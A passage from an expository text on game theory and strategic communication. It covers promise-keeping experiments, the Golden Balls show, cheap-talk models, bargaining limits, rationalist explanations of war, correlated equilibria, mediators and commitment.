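Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time with their original partner, but only 54% of the time when they were switched to a new partner who had received the promise from someone else. They believed the new partner expected about as much as the original one, but they had promised the new partner nothing. Guilt over disappointing expectations therefore can't be the whole explanation for why people keep promises.

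This result rules out guilt over expectations in general, but people may feel guilty only about expectations they raised themselves. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in *Promises and Expectations* (2017) by varying how likely the promisor was to be able to perform, which changed how much the recipient could expect. Promisors who turned out to be able to perform did so more often when the recipient had expected more. Both a person's own promise and the other's reliance on it therefore seem to affect whether the person performs. The wording of the promise also matters. Agranov notes that when Charness and Dufwenberg replaced free messages with the ready-made "I promise to choose Roll", the new message did not make A players more willing to go in.

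Neither motive contradicts the theory of cheap talk, because both change the payoffs. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other does, so someone who minds breaking a promise more than losing 1 point will keep it. Conscience then deters defection as a contract's penalty would, but without a third party to see who defected. An agent that doesn't mind breaking promises has the same incentive to defect after making one, however well promises work between people. If the other player believes the promise and cooperates, such an agent can defect and get 3 points.

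### Larger sums on television

Laboratory stakes are small, so a student may keep a promise because breaking it would gain only a few dollars. The British game show *Golden Balls* tests promises with more money at stake. At the end of each episode, two contestants talk face to face and then secretly choose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant never wins less by stealing than by splitting, and wins more if the other splits.

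In *Split or Steal?* (2012), Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler examined the choices of 574 contestants, who played for jackpots averaging more than £13,000. A contestant who splits an average jackpot with someone who also splits gives up more than £6,500, but 53% of contestants chose to split. They split more often when the jackpot was small, and the rate levelled off at around half for large jackpots. Contestants who made an explicit promise were about 30 percentage points more likely to split than those who did not. There was little sign that contestants split more often when they had reason to expect the other to split, which is at odds with Farrell and Rabin's reading of the laboratory evidence.

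The promises may not have caused the splitting, since people who already intended to split may have been more willing to promise. Evidence from a Dutch show with a similar final round supports this explanation. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven found in 2010 that contestants who promised on their own initiative were much more likely to share, but that promises prompted by the host did not predict sharing. Television contestants also have a reason to keep their promises that laboratory subjects lack, because friends, colleagues and a large audience see who lied.

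Uyanga Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder studied the wording of the British contestants' statements in *Malleable Lies* (2019). They reasoned that a contestant who means to steal but dislikes lying will choose words that can later pass as true. "I want us both to go home with something" does not say that the speaker will split, and "I'll split if you do" commits the speaker only if the other contestant splits. Contestants who made such implicit or conditional statements were less likely to split than those who said plainly that they would. A listener can use this clue only because the speaker dislikes lying. An agent that did not mind lying could say "I will split" just as firmly when it was about to steal.

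## How much private information can talk convey, and what does the rest cost?

People also talk about what they already know, such as how able they are, what an object is worth to them or how long they could keep fighting. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally wanted the demanding job whether or not she could do it, so her employer learned nothing from her claim that she could. Often the two sides' interests are closer. If a job far beyond her ability would make Sally miserable, she will want to exaggerate a little but not a lot, and her employer can learn something from what she says.

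### Why vague messages work when precise ones fail

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn in such a case. In the simplest version of their model, Sally's ability *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only she knows it. She sends a costless message, and her employer then gives her a job of difficulty *a*. The employer wants the difficulty to match her ability and loses (*a* − *θ*)². Sally wants a slightly harder, better-paid job and loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)². Both know the bias *b*, which measures the conflict between them.

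Sally cannot credibly state her exact ability. If her employer believed every figure, she would add *b* to hers, and if the employer subtracted *b* from every figure, she would add 2*b*. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument defeats only precise messages. If the employer responds in just a few different ways, the smallest exaggeration open to Sally may be too large to tempt her. The equilibrium follows in four steps:

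1. After each message, the employer chooses the average ability of the people who would send it, because the average minimises the expected squared loss.
2. Suppose two messages lead to jobs of different difficulty. Sally prefers whichever job is closer to *θ* + *b*. At one cut-off ability she is indifferent, below it she prefers the easier job, and above it the harder one. The abilities behind each message therefore form an unbroken interval.
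3. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be three neighbouring cut-offs. The employer responds to each interval with its midpoint, and at ability *y* Sally must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side. Her ideal job, *y* + *b*, must lie halfway between them, so *y* + *b* − (*x* + *y*)/2 = (*y* + *z*)/2 − (*y* + *b*). This simplifies to *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it.
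4. If the lowest interval has length *w*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The total must be 1 and *w* must be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 1/4 or more, only one interval fits, so Sally's message conveys no information. As the bias shrinks towards zero, the possible number of messages grows without limit. Low claims are more precise than high ones, because an employer who expects exaggeration has less reason to doubt a modest claim. Crawford and Sobel found the same interval pattern for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, leaving the theorem intact.

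### The cost of what remains unsaid

With a bias of 1/20, three intervals fit because 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, which is less than 1, but four do not because 2 × 4 × 3 × 1/20 = 1.2. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the others have lengths 1/3 and 8/15, so the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. The employer responds with jobs of difficulty 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15.

An interval of length *L* contributes *L*³/12 to the employer's expected loss. Sally's expected loss is always *b*² higher, because the job falls short of her ideal by *b* on average.

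| What Sally conveys | Cut-offs | Employer's expected loss | Sally's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| One of two messages | 2/5 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| One of three messages | 2/15 and 7/15 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Her exact ability (not an equilibrium) | None | 0 | 0.0025 |

Talk removes about four fifths of the employer's loss. The remaining loss hurts Sally just as much, so she too would gain on average if she could commit to telling the exact truth. Alternatively, the employer could let Sally choose the job. She would choose one of difficulty *θ* + *b*, and the employer would lose only 0.0025. Both remedies require a commitment, which cheap talk does not provide.

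The first three rows of the table are all equilibria. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a set of MIT notes on cheap talk, describes a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for choosing among them. Everyone in this model wants to seem more able, so a Sally of ability 0 should be able to admit it and be believed. An equilibrium fails the test if she would prefer to do so. The two-message equilibrium fails because it gives her a job of difficulty 1/5, which is further from her ideal of 1/20 than 0 is. The three-message equilibrium gives her 1/15, which is closer to her ideal than 0 is, so only this equilibrium, the most informative one, passes.

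A speaker with more than one thing to talk about can sometimes be credible even when she always wants the same outcome. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and cares only about selling one of them, no matter which. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller gains nothing by praising both goods, but she can honestly say which is better. The buyer then expects the better good to be worth 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, because a seller with even a slight private preference for selling one of the goods might recommend that one regardless of quality.

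A second informed speaker can also help. If the listener can respond to conflicting reports with an action that both speakers dislike, each has a reason to tell the truth when the other does.

### Haggling over one object

Sally and her employer both want a good match. A buyer and a seller both want a worthwhile trade to happen, but their interests are directly opposed on the price. The theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, under these assumptions:

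- Each trader's value is private, independent of the other's, and could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The two ranges overlap.
- Neither trader minds risk, and each measures the gain from a sale as the difference between value and price.
- Trade is voluntary, so each trader, knowing their own value, must expect not to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when it is worth more to the buyer.

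Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to make their proof cover every possible procedure, with any number of offers, deadlines and conversations. A go-between could ask both traders for their values, work out what each would have done in the original procedure, and do it for them. A trader who could gain by lying to the go-between could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if their value were different. In equilibrium neither trader can gain this way, so the proof only needs to consider go-betweens to whom both traders tell the truth.

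Each trader must expect to profit at least as much from honesty as from lying, and the gains from trade are too small to ensure this. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more. A seller with value *s* then sells with probability 1 − *s*. She could pose as a seller with a slightly higher value and sell on that seller's terms, earning the same profit plus the difference in value whenever a sale went through. To keep her honest, the procedure must let her expected profit rise at the rate 1 − *s* as her value falls. Adding up these increases from the top of the range down to *s* gives her an expected profit of at least (1 − *s*)²/2, which averages 1/6 over all sellers. By the same reasoning, the buyer needs an average of 1/6. Together they must expect 1/3, but the trades produce an average gain of only 1/6,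 so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this case completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The expected gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible 1/6. The procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the trades with the smallest gains.

A simple auction achieves this maximum. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the scale runs from $0 to $100 instead, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48, so they don't trade and miss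 a joint gain of $20. Promising further rounds would not raise the expected total gain, because the theorem already covers procedures with several rounds.

A broker who keeps some of the money reduces the gains from trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximizing broker who controls the only channel of trade arranges a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which eliminates half of the possible gains.

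This result depends on its assumptions. If the object is worth either $1 or $4 to the seller and either $0 or $3 to the buyer, with no values in between, a fixed price of $2 secures every worthwhile trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that a trader's gain is simply value minus price, and found that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect the traders' preferences too strongly. A later version of the paper cites many results in which the losses shrink as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, so the problem is hardest for two parties who can deal only with each other.

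### What talk adds to bargaining

Since the theorem covers procedures that include conversation, cheap talk cannot raise the expected gains above 9/64 in the uniform case. It can still change which trades happen and at what price. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed that a trader can credibly signal a willingness to negotiate seriously. A buyer who sounds keen keeps the seller negotiating but invites a higher price. A trader with a lot to gain will accept that tradeoff, while one with little to gain would rather sound indifferent and risk ending the negotiation.

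In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use a round number to show that they will accept a lower price for a quick sale.

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) let pairs communicate before an auction in which both values were private. The pairs exceeded the equilibrium level of efficiency, especially when they met face to face. They did so by agreeing on a single price that reflected both values, which both then submitted. The $40 seller and the $60 buyer could settle on $50 in this way and make the trade they would miss in equilibrium.

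McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication*, compared face-to-face talk, written talk and no talk. Pairs who could communicate achieved 98% of the possible gains. The researchers attribute this to disclosure and reciprocity between the negotiators. Farrell and Rabin interpreted earlier results by Valley's group as evidence that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

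These results are consistent with the theorem, which describes traders who lie whenever they gain by it. Honest traders are vulnerable to them, as the honest buyer in Myerson's example was to a seller who overstated how much she valued the item.

Outside the laboratory, the gain from talk is smaller. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied an online marketplace that introduced messages between bargainers. Typically 44% of negotiations ended in a sale, and messages raised the chance of a sale by 8 percentage points for traders who used them. The effect grew over the first four weeks, perhaps because people were learning how to use the messages.

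### When silence gives the secret away

Sometimes a party can prove what it says with an invoice, a medical record or an inspection report. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a game with verifiable information as one in which each type of speaker has a message that only that type can send. The theory of such games began with papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, these papers assume that people can withhold information but not lie.

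Suppose each seller has a certificate that rates her car from 0 to 100, all ratings are equally likely, and buyers pay a price equal to the rating they expect. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would pay 50, so every seller with a rating above 50 would show hers. Buyers would then infer that a silent seller had a rating below 50 and offer 25, so sellers with ratings above 25 would show theirs too. This stops only when buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst rating, because at any earlier stage some silent sellers have better cars than the average silent seller and gain by showing their certificates.

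This argument holds only if proof is free and buyers know that the seller has a certificate. If showing a certificate costs 10, a seller with a rating of 20 nets 10 whether or not they show it, so sellers with lower ratings stay silent and receive 10. If half of all sellers, whatever the quality of their cars, have no certificate, a silent seller may have nothing to show. Buyers then pay about 41 for a car with no rating shown, and sellers whose certificates show less than that can stay silent and get the same price.

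People can also stay silent for reasons unrelated to what they know. In Farrell and Rabin's "right-to-silence game", Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells her employer, he hires her only for that task, which is worth 2 to her. If she stays silent, he hires her as a manager and lets her decide, which is worth 3. She prefers silence whichever task is the right one, so her silence doesn't reveal which it is.

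In a negotiation over price, a seller with high costs would like to prove them, so buyers would come to assume that a seller who offers no proof has low costs. If both sides could prove their values freely, this pressure would lead them to reveal those values and remove the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. But few people can document what an object is worth to them, and an agent may know its principal's wishes only secondhand. A party may also be willing to disclose only if the other side does too, which requires a commitment conditional on the other side's.

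### War as a failed bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used private information to explain why states go to war instead of finding a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute $100. Each could pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

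One reason states fight is that one of them doesn't know what war would cost the other. In a modified version of the example, state A makes a single demand, and war would cost state B $40 with probability 2/3 and $10 otherwise. Only B knows its cost. If A demands $60, B always accepts, because the remaining $40 is at least as good as war. If A demands $90, B accepts only if its cost is high. A's payoff from war is $30, so its expected payoff from this demand is 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 30 = $70. A does better with the larger demand, even though it leads to war one time in three. When war happens, both states would have preferred a division of, say, $55 for A and $45 for B.

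B could announce in advance that war would cost it little. But if A responded by demanding less, a B with high costs would make the same announcement. Fearon proved that in any equilibrium of this kind of game where A does not randomise its demand, costless announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. To be credible, B must do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and such actions can make war more likely.

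Fearon finds this pattern in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not stand for threats or military action against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to make them whether or not it would fight. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also had a reason to conceal information. He did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and Britain's stronger warning came only on 29 July.

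In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own army. Russia had no reason to trust mere claims about that army's quality. Japan could not safely prove its advantage by explaining its plan of attack, because that would have made the plan less likely to succeed, so the pressure to disclose failed.

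Private information explains less than these cases suggest. Fearon accepts that states always have secrets and reasons to mislead, so these alone cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, A makes the same demand every time, and whether war follows depends on which B it faces. If secret strength were often decisive, rational leaders should lower their own estimate of winning when the other side bargains hard, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He took this as a sign that disagreements about strength may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from secrets.

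His other main explanation for war does not depend on private information. A state that is growing stronger may offer its rival generous terms today, but it cannot commit to not demanding more once it is stronger. If the rival expects its position to weaken enough, it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even when both sides agree on their relative strength and the costs of war.

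## What does a mediator add to talk?

A mediator who only gives advice can help in cases where talk fell short, such as those of Farrell's couple and of Sally and her employer. To help in the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator needs the power to act for the players.

### Private advice

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
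|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so there are two equilibria in which exactly one swerves. In a third, each swerves with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine, and each expects a payoff of 14/3 (about 4.67). If they toss a coin in public to decide who swerves, they never crash, but each expects only 4.5.

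A mediator can do better by picking one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately telling each driver what to do. Both drivers know these probabilities, but neither hears the advice to the other. Each gains by obeying if the other does:

- A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other heard "swerve". Going straight pays 7 and swerving pays 6.
- A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and going straight pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

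Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than in the mixed equilibrium or with the coin. The scheme works only because the advice is private. If each driver also heard the other's advice, each would want to go straight whenever both were told to swerve. The mediator can raise the probability of telling both to swerve to 1/2, which gives each driver 5.25. Above 1/2, a driver told to swerve would go straight instead.

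Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the idea behind this scheme, which theorists now call correlated equilibrium. Let *p*(*a*, *c*) be the probability that the mediator recommends action *a* to a player and actions *c* to the others, and let *u* be that player's payoff. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if, for every player, every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a*′,

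Σ *p*(*a*, *c*) [*u*(*a*, *c*) − *u*(*a*′, *c*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the possible *c*. In words, no player who hears a recommendation expects to gain by ignoring it while the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition.

Aumann's own version needed no mediator. Forges and Ray (2024), in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, retell his example, which uses a slightly larger game that contains the four payoffs above. A random device produces A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether A came up, and the other learns only whether C did. If each player goes straight when their letter comes up and swerves otherwise, they produce the same three outcomes. Any random event that the players observe in different ways can therefore replace the mediator.

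Forges and Ray note that a mediator's advice cannot improve on Nash equilibrium when two players' interests are directly opposed, or in some standard models of competing firms. Where advice should help, people mostly follow it. They report a 2010 experiment by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich in which players of chicken followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. The reason people follow advice is less clear, since some may do so without working out whether it is in their interest.

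### Advice based on private information

In the 1980s Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson extended Aumann's idea to players who know things that others don't:

1. Each player privately reports their information to the mediator.
2. The mediator applies a known rule, which may involve chance, and privately recommends an action to each player.
3. The players choose their actions.

The rule is a communication equilibrium if no player can gain by lying to the mediator, disobeying its advice, or doing both. The combination has to be checked separately because a lie may help a player only if the player then ignores the resulting advice. Like the go-between in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof, such a mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of any conversation. Talk therefore cannot achieve more than communication equilibria do, however many rounds it lasts.

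Sally's case shows why a mediator may want to add noise to what it reports. Suppose her bias is 1/4, so a single message from her conveys nothing and the employer's expected loss stays at 0.083. Suppose a mediator then asks Sally whether her ability is above 1/5. If she answers no, the mediator reports "low" to the employer. If she answers yes, the mediator reports "high" five times out of six and "low" the rest of the time.

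Sally's ability then averages 3/10 after a "low" report and 3/5 after a "high" one, so the employer offers jobs of those difficulties. If her ability is 1/5, her ideal job has difficulty 1/5 + 1/4 = 9/20, halfway between the two. If her ability is below 1/5, she prefers the easier job and answers no, and if it is above 1/5, she prefers the harder job and answers yes. Honesty is therefore in her interest. The employer's expected loss falls to 0.063, and Sally's falls by the same amount.

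The deliberate errors make this possible. Without them, a "low" report would show that Sally was in the bottom fifth and get her a job of difficulty 1/10, and half the people in that fifth would rather claim more ability. Sally could not introduce the errors herself, because she would ask for the harder job whenever she wanted it.

Longer conversations can achieve some of this without a mediator. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, cite a proof by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that three rounds of talk can leave both Sally and her employer better off than a single round. They also cite a 2009 result by Maria Goltsman and colleagues that no finite number of rounds can match a mediator once the conflict of interest is large enough.

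### Replacing the mediator with a conversation

A discreet and impartial mediator may be hard to find, so theorists have asked when the players can produce the same private recommendations by talking among themselves.

Two players cannot use ordinary talk to do all that a mediator can. Each hears everything the other says, so both know the whole conversation when it ends, and they must then play a Nash equilibrium. Their expected payoffs are therefore an average of Nash equilibrium payoffs. In chicken, no such average gives both drivers more than 14/3, so talk can't get them the 5 each that is possible with a mediator.

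With more players, some can exchange messages that others don't hear. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2002) illustrates how this helps. In its example, three players want to choose one of three plans at random so that the third player learns only their own part.

1. Player 1 secretly picks two random ways of reordering the plans, *σ* and *α*. Player 2 secretly picks a plan, *x*. The group's plan will be *σ*(*x*), which no one knows yet.
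2. Player 1 tells player 2 the combined reordering, *σ* followed by *α*. Because *α* is random, this reveals nothing about *σ*.
3. Player 2 applies the combined reordering to *x* and sends the result, a disguised version of the group's plan, to player 3.
4. Player 1 sends player 3 a key that translates each disguised plan into an action for player 3, who looks up what to do.

Player 2 can ruin this by sending the wrong disguised plan, so the main difficulty is keeping the players honest. Imre Bárány proved in 1992 that four or more players can reproduce, without a mediator, any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. In his procedure, two players send each message to a third. If the receiver gets two different versions, he stops the conversation, everyone checks the record, and the others hold the cheater to the lowest payoff they can impose. Forges had shown in 1990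 that four or more players can also reproduce communication equilibria.

Gerardi explains why players may not behave as these results require. Punishing a cheat may hurt the punishers, which makes the threat hard to believe, and a receiver who notices the cheating may do better to keep quiet. Elchanan Ben-Porath's solution avoids both problems with as few as three players. They punish a cheat by switching to an ordinary equilibrium that every player likes less than the mediated outcome, but some games have no such equilibrium. Gerardi's own solution works without one but needs five players. Three of them send each message to a fourth, who believes the majority, so a single liar has no effect. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) has since shown that four players are enough, even when every threat must be credible.

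These procedures guard against one cheat acting alone. Ittai Abraham and colleagues worked out how many players are needed to withstand a coalition of up to *k* players plus up to *t* others whose aims are unknown and who may do anything. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, plain talk can replace the mediator if there are more than 3*k* + 3*t* players. With encryption that no one has the computing power to break, more than *k* + 3*t* players are enough to come as close as they like to the mediator's result.

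| Largest coalition (*k*) | Unpredictable players (*t*) | Players needed with plain talk | With encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

With fewer players, plain talk generally fails unless the players know one another's payoffs, which they need to design punishments like Ben-Porath's. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) proved in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that three players generally cannot replace a mediator within any number of rounds fixed in advance.

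The top row of the table includes the two drivers. They could replace the mediator with sealed envelopes. They would put the two halves of each outcome into a pair of envelopes, shuffle the three pairs and pick one, and each driver would open only their own half. Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed in 2000 that encryption can replace the envelopes. One driver encrypts and shuffles the pairs, the other picks a pair without being able to read it, and they decrypt it so that each learns only their own half.

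One driver may learn their half first and then refuse to continue. In chicken, the other driver can then go straight, which leaves the quitter with 2 at best. Staying in the procedure was worth 4 to a driver who had drawn "swerve" and 7 to one who had drawn "straight", so neither gains by quitting. The threat is credible because going straight is also the best reply to a quitter who swerves. Ben-Porath's 1998 paper *Correlation without Mediation* generalizes this kind of punishment, requiring that each player expect more than in their worst Nash equilibrium.

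### A mediator that acts for the players

Advice cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who hears "cooperate" still earns 1 more by defecting. In other games, it can help to require the players to accept or reject the mediator's plan before they hear their part of it. Forges and Ray describe a 1978 example by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial in which each player gets 3 in the only correlated equilibrium but 4 if both sign up to a random plan in advance. This is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player has signed up to cooperate whatever the other does, the other gains by staying out and defecting, so the mediator's choice must depend on who has signed up.

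Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed such a mediator. Players may still act for themselves, but they can also delegate their move, and a player who delegates cannot take it back. For the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate and will defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, the game becomes:

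| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Both players delegating is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the new game, and it results in both cooperating. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this a mediated equilibrium. It is also a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can all gain by deviating together, because one player can get more than 2 only if the other gets 0.

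Both players defecting is still an equilibrium. A player who expects the other to defect gets 1 by either defecting or delegating, so has no reason to change. But this equilibrium is fragile, because a player never gets less by delegating than by defecting, and gets more if the other delegates. If the other player delegates with any probability *q* > 0 and otherwise defects, the expected payoff is 1 + *q* from delegating and 1 from defecting.

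A mediator with money could remove the bad equilibrium. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) describes two users who each choose between a fast server, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a server halves its value to each user. A mediator promises to pay the first user 10 if both choose the fast server and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user then does best on the fast server whatever the second does, and the second does best on the slow server whatever the first does, so they choose different servers and the mediator pays nothing. Similarly, in the mediated prisoner's dilemma, promising 0.1 to anyone who delegates alone would make delegating better than defecting whatever the other player does. Both players would then delegate, and the mediator would again pay nothing.

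Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups because some members may gain by leaving together. Tennenholtz reports that in a game where *n* players have identical positions, a mediator can secure the highest total payoff against joint defection by any group of up to *k* players whenever *n* is divisible by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*). He gives the example of Israel's parliament, which has 120 members, or 5!, so a mediator could secure that payoff in such a game among them against groups of up to five.

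### Trust in the mediator

All these results assume that the mediator follows its announced rule, but a player may be unable to tell whether it does when it only gives advice. In chicken, a mediator who favoured one driver could always tell that driver to go straight and the other to swerve. The other driver would get 2 instead of an expected 5, but a single game would not reveal the bias, because an honest mediator would also tell that driver to swerve two times in three. Envelopes and encryption protect against this kind of bias. A mediator that acts for the players is easier to check if it publishes a rule with no randomness, as the one in the prisoner's dilemma does.

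Even when the mediator's rule is public, someone has to write it, and the players may want different rules. Suppose the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates for the row player when both delegate, but defects for the column player 40% of the time. The row player then expects 1.2 and the column player 2.4. Both still prefer delegating to the 1 they would get by defecting, but the column player has reason to argue for this rule and the row player for the same rule with the roles swapped. Gerardi makes the same point about machines, which someone impartial has to program because the players would program them in their own favour. Instead of relying on an impartial programmer, Tewolde and colleagues had language models propose mediators and vote on them.

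Mediators also differ in how much they learn. The mediator in the prisoner's dilemma needs to know only who has delegated, while one running a communication equilibrium has to collect everyone's private information. Vida and Forges found that two players can reach essentially any communication equilibrium without telling the mediator anything, if it gives each of them private instructions before they talk. They follow these instructions in a conversation where only one round matters, and neither can tell which round it is until it is over. A player who cheats before then gains no useful information and faces punishment. The players cannot set a time limit for the conversation in advance.

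Outsiders may have reason to worry about a mediator that the players trust. Two sellers who would otherwise undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a mediator who helps them keep prices high is running a cartel. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) examines when even the most powerful mediator would change nothing. For this to happen, after each player's payoffs are rescaled, one outcome must have a higher total payoff than any other, and each player must be able to guarantee at least their payoff from that outcome by playing their own part. Any other plan would lower the total, so at least one player would get less than they could guarantee alone and would refuse to delegate. Regulators can use fines to give a market this structure, and the fines are often much smaller than those needed to make the desired behaviour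 dominant.

Players who can refuse to delegate to a mediator are not under central control, but refusing can leave them worse off. Suppose a mediator in chicken announces that, if both drivers delegate, it will make the row driver swerve and the column driver go straight nine times out of ten, and the reverse one time in ten. If only one delegates, it will go straight on that driver's behalf. The row driver expects 2.5 from delegating and at most 2 from refusing, so delegating is better, even though the same driver could have expected 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium without a mediator. If the mediator had to withdraw whenever either driver refused, and both then expected to play the mixed equilibrium, the row driver could turn down any offer below 14/3.

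## When does binding oneself help, and when does it cause conflict?

The mediator in the last example influenced the players by fixing its threat in advance, and a player can do the same alone. If one driver in the game of chicken visibly locks the steering wheel, the other will swerve and get 2 rather than crash and get 0, and the driver with the locked wheel gets 7. Thomas Schelling built his 1956 essay on bargaining around the idea that having fewer options can be an advantage because it changes what the other side does. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* quotes his example of union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks, which makes it harder for the leaders to settle for less.

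### The advantage of committing first

In the battle of the sexes, suppose Pat buys a non-refundable opera ticket and shows it to Chris. Chris now gets 1 by going to the opera and 0 by going to the fight, so they meet at the opera and Pat gets 2. If Chris commits to the fight first, Chris gets the 2 instead. Xiong (2018) uses this game in *Commitment Design* to show how much can depend on who commits first. A mere announcement would work as well only if Chris could not reply, whereas no reply can undo Pat's purchase.

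In the stag hunt, one hunter's commitment helps both. If Calliope sees Artemis give away her rabbit snares, she expects a payoff of 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits, so both hunt stag. Aumann's objection to talk no longer applies, because Artemis can't hunt rabbits, whatever she says.

An unconditional commitment gains a player nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player commits to cooperating, the other defects and gets 3, while the committed player gets 0. If one commits to defecting, both get 1, as they would without the commitment. To do better, a player would need a conditional commitment, binding itself to cooperate if the other player does and to defect otherwise.

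Pat's ticket works only under three conditions:

- Chris must know about it. Otherwise Chris may go to the fight, and both get 0.
- Changing plans must cost Pat enough. If Chris insists on the fight, Pat gets 0 at the opera and 1 at the fight, so Pat will give in unless wasting the ticket costs more than 1.
- Pat must commit before Chris does. If Chris has already committed to the fight, the ticket only ensures that they spend the evening apart.

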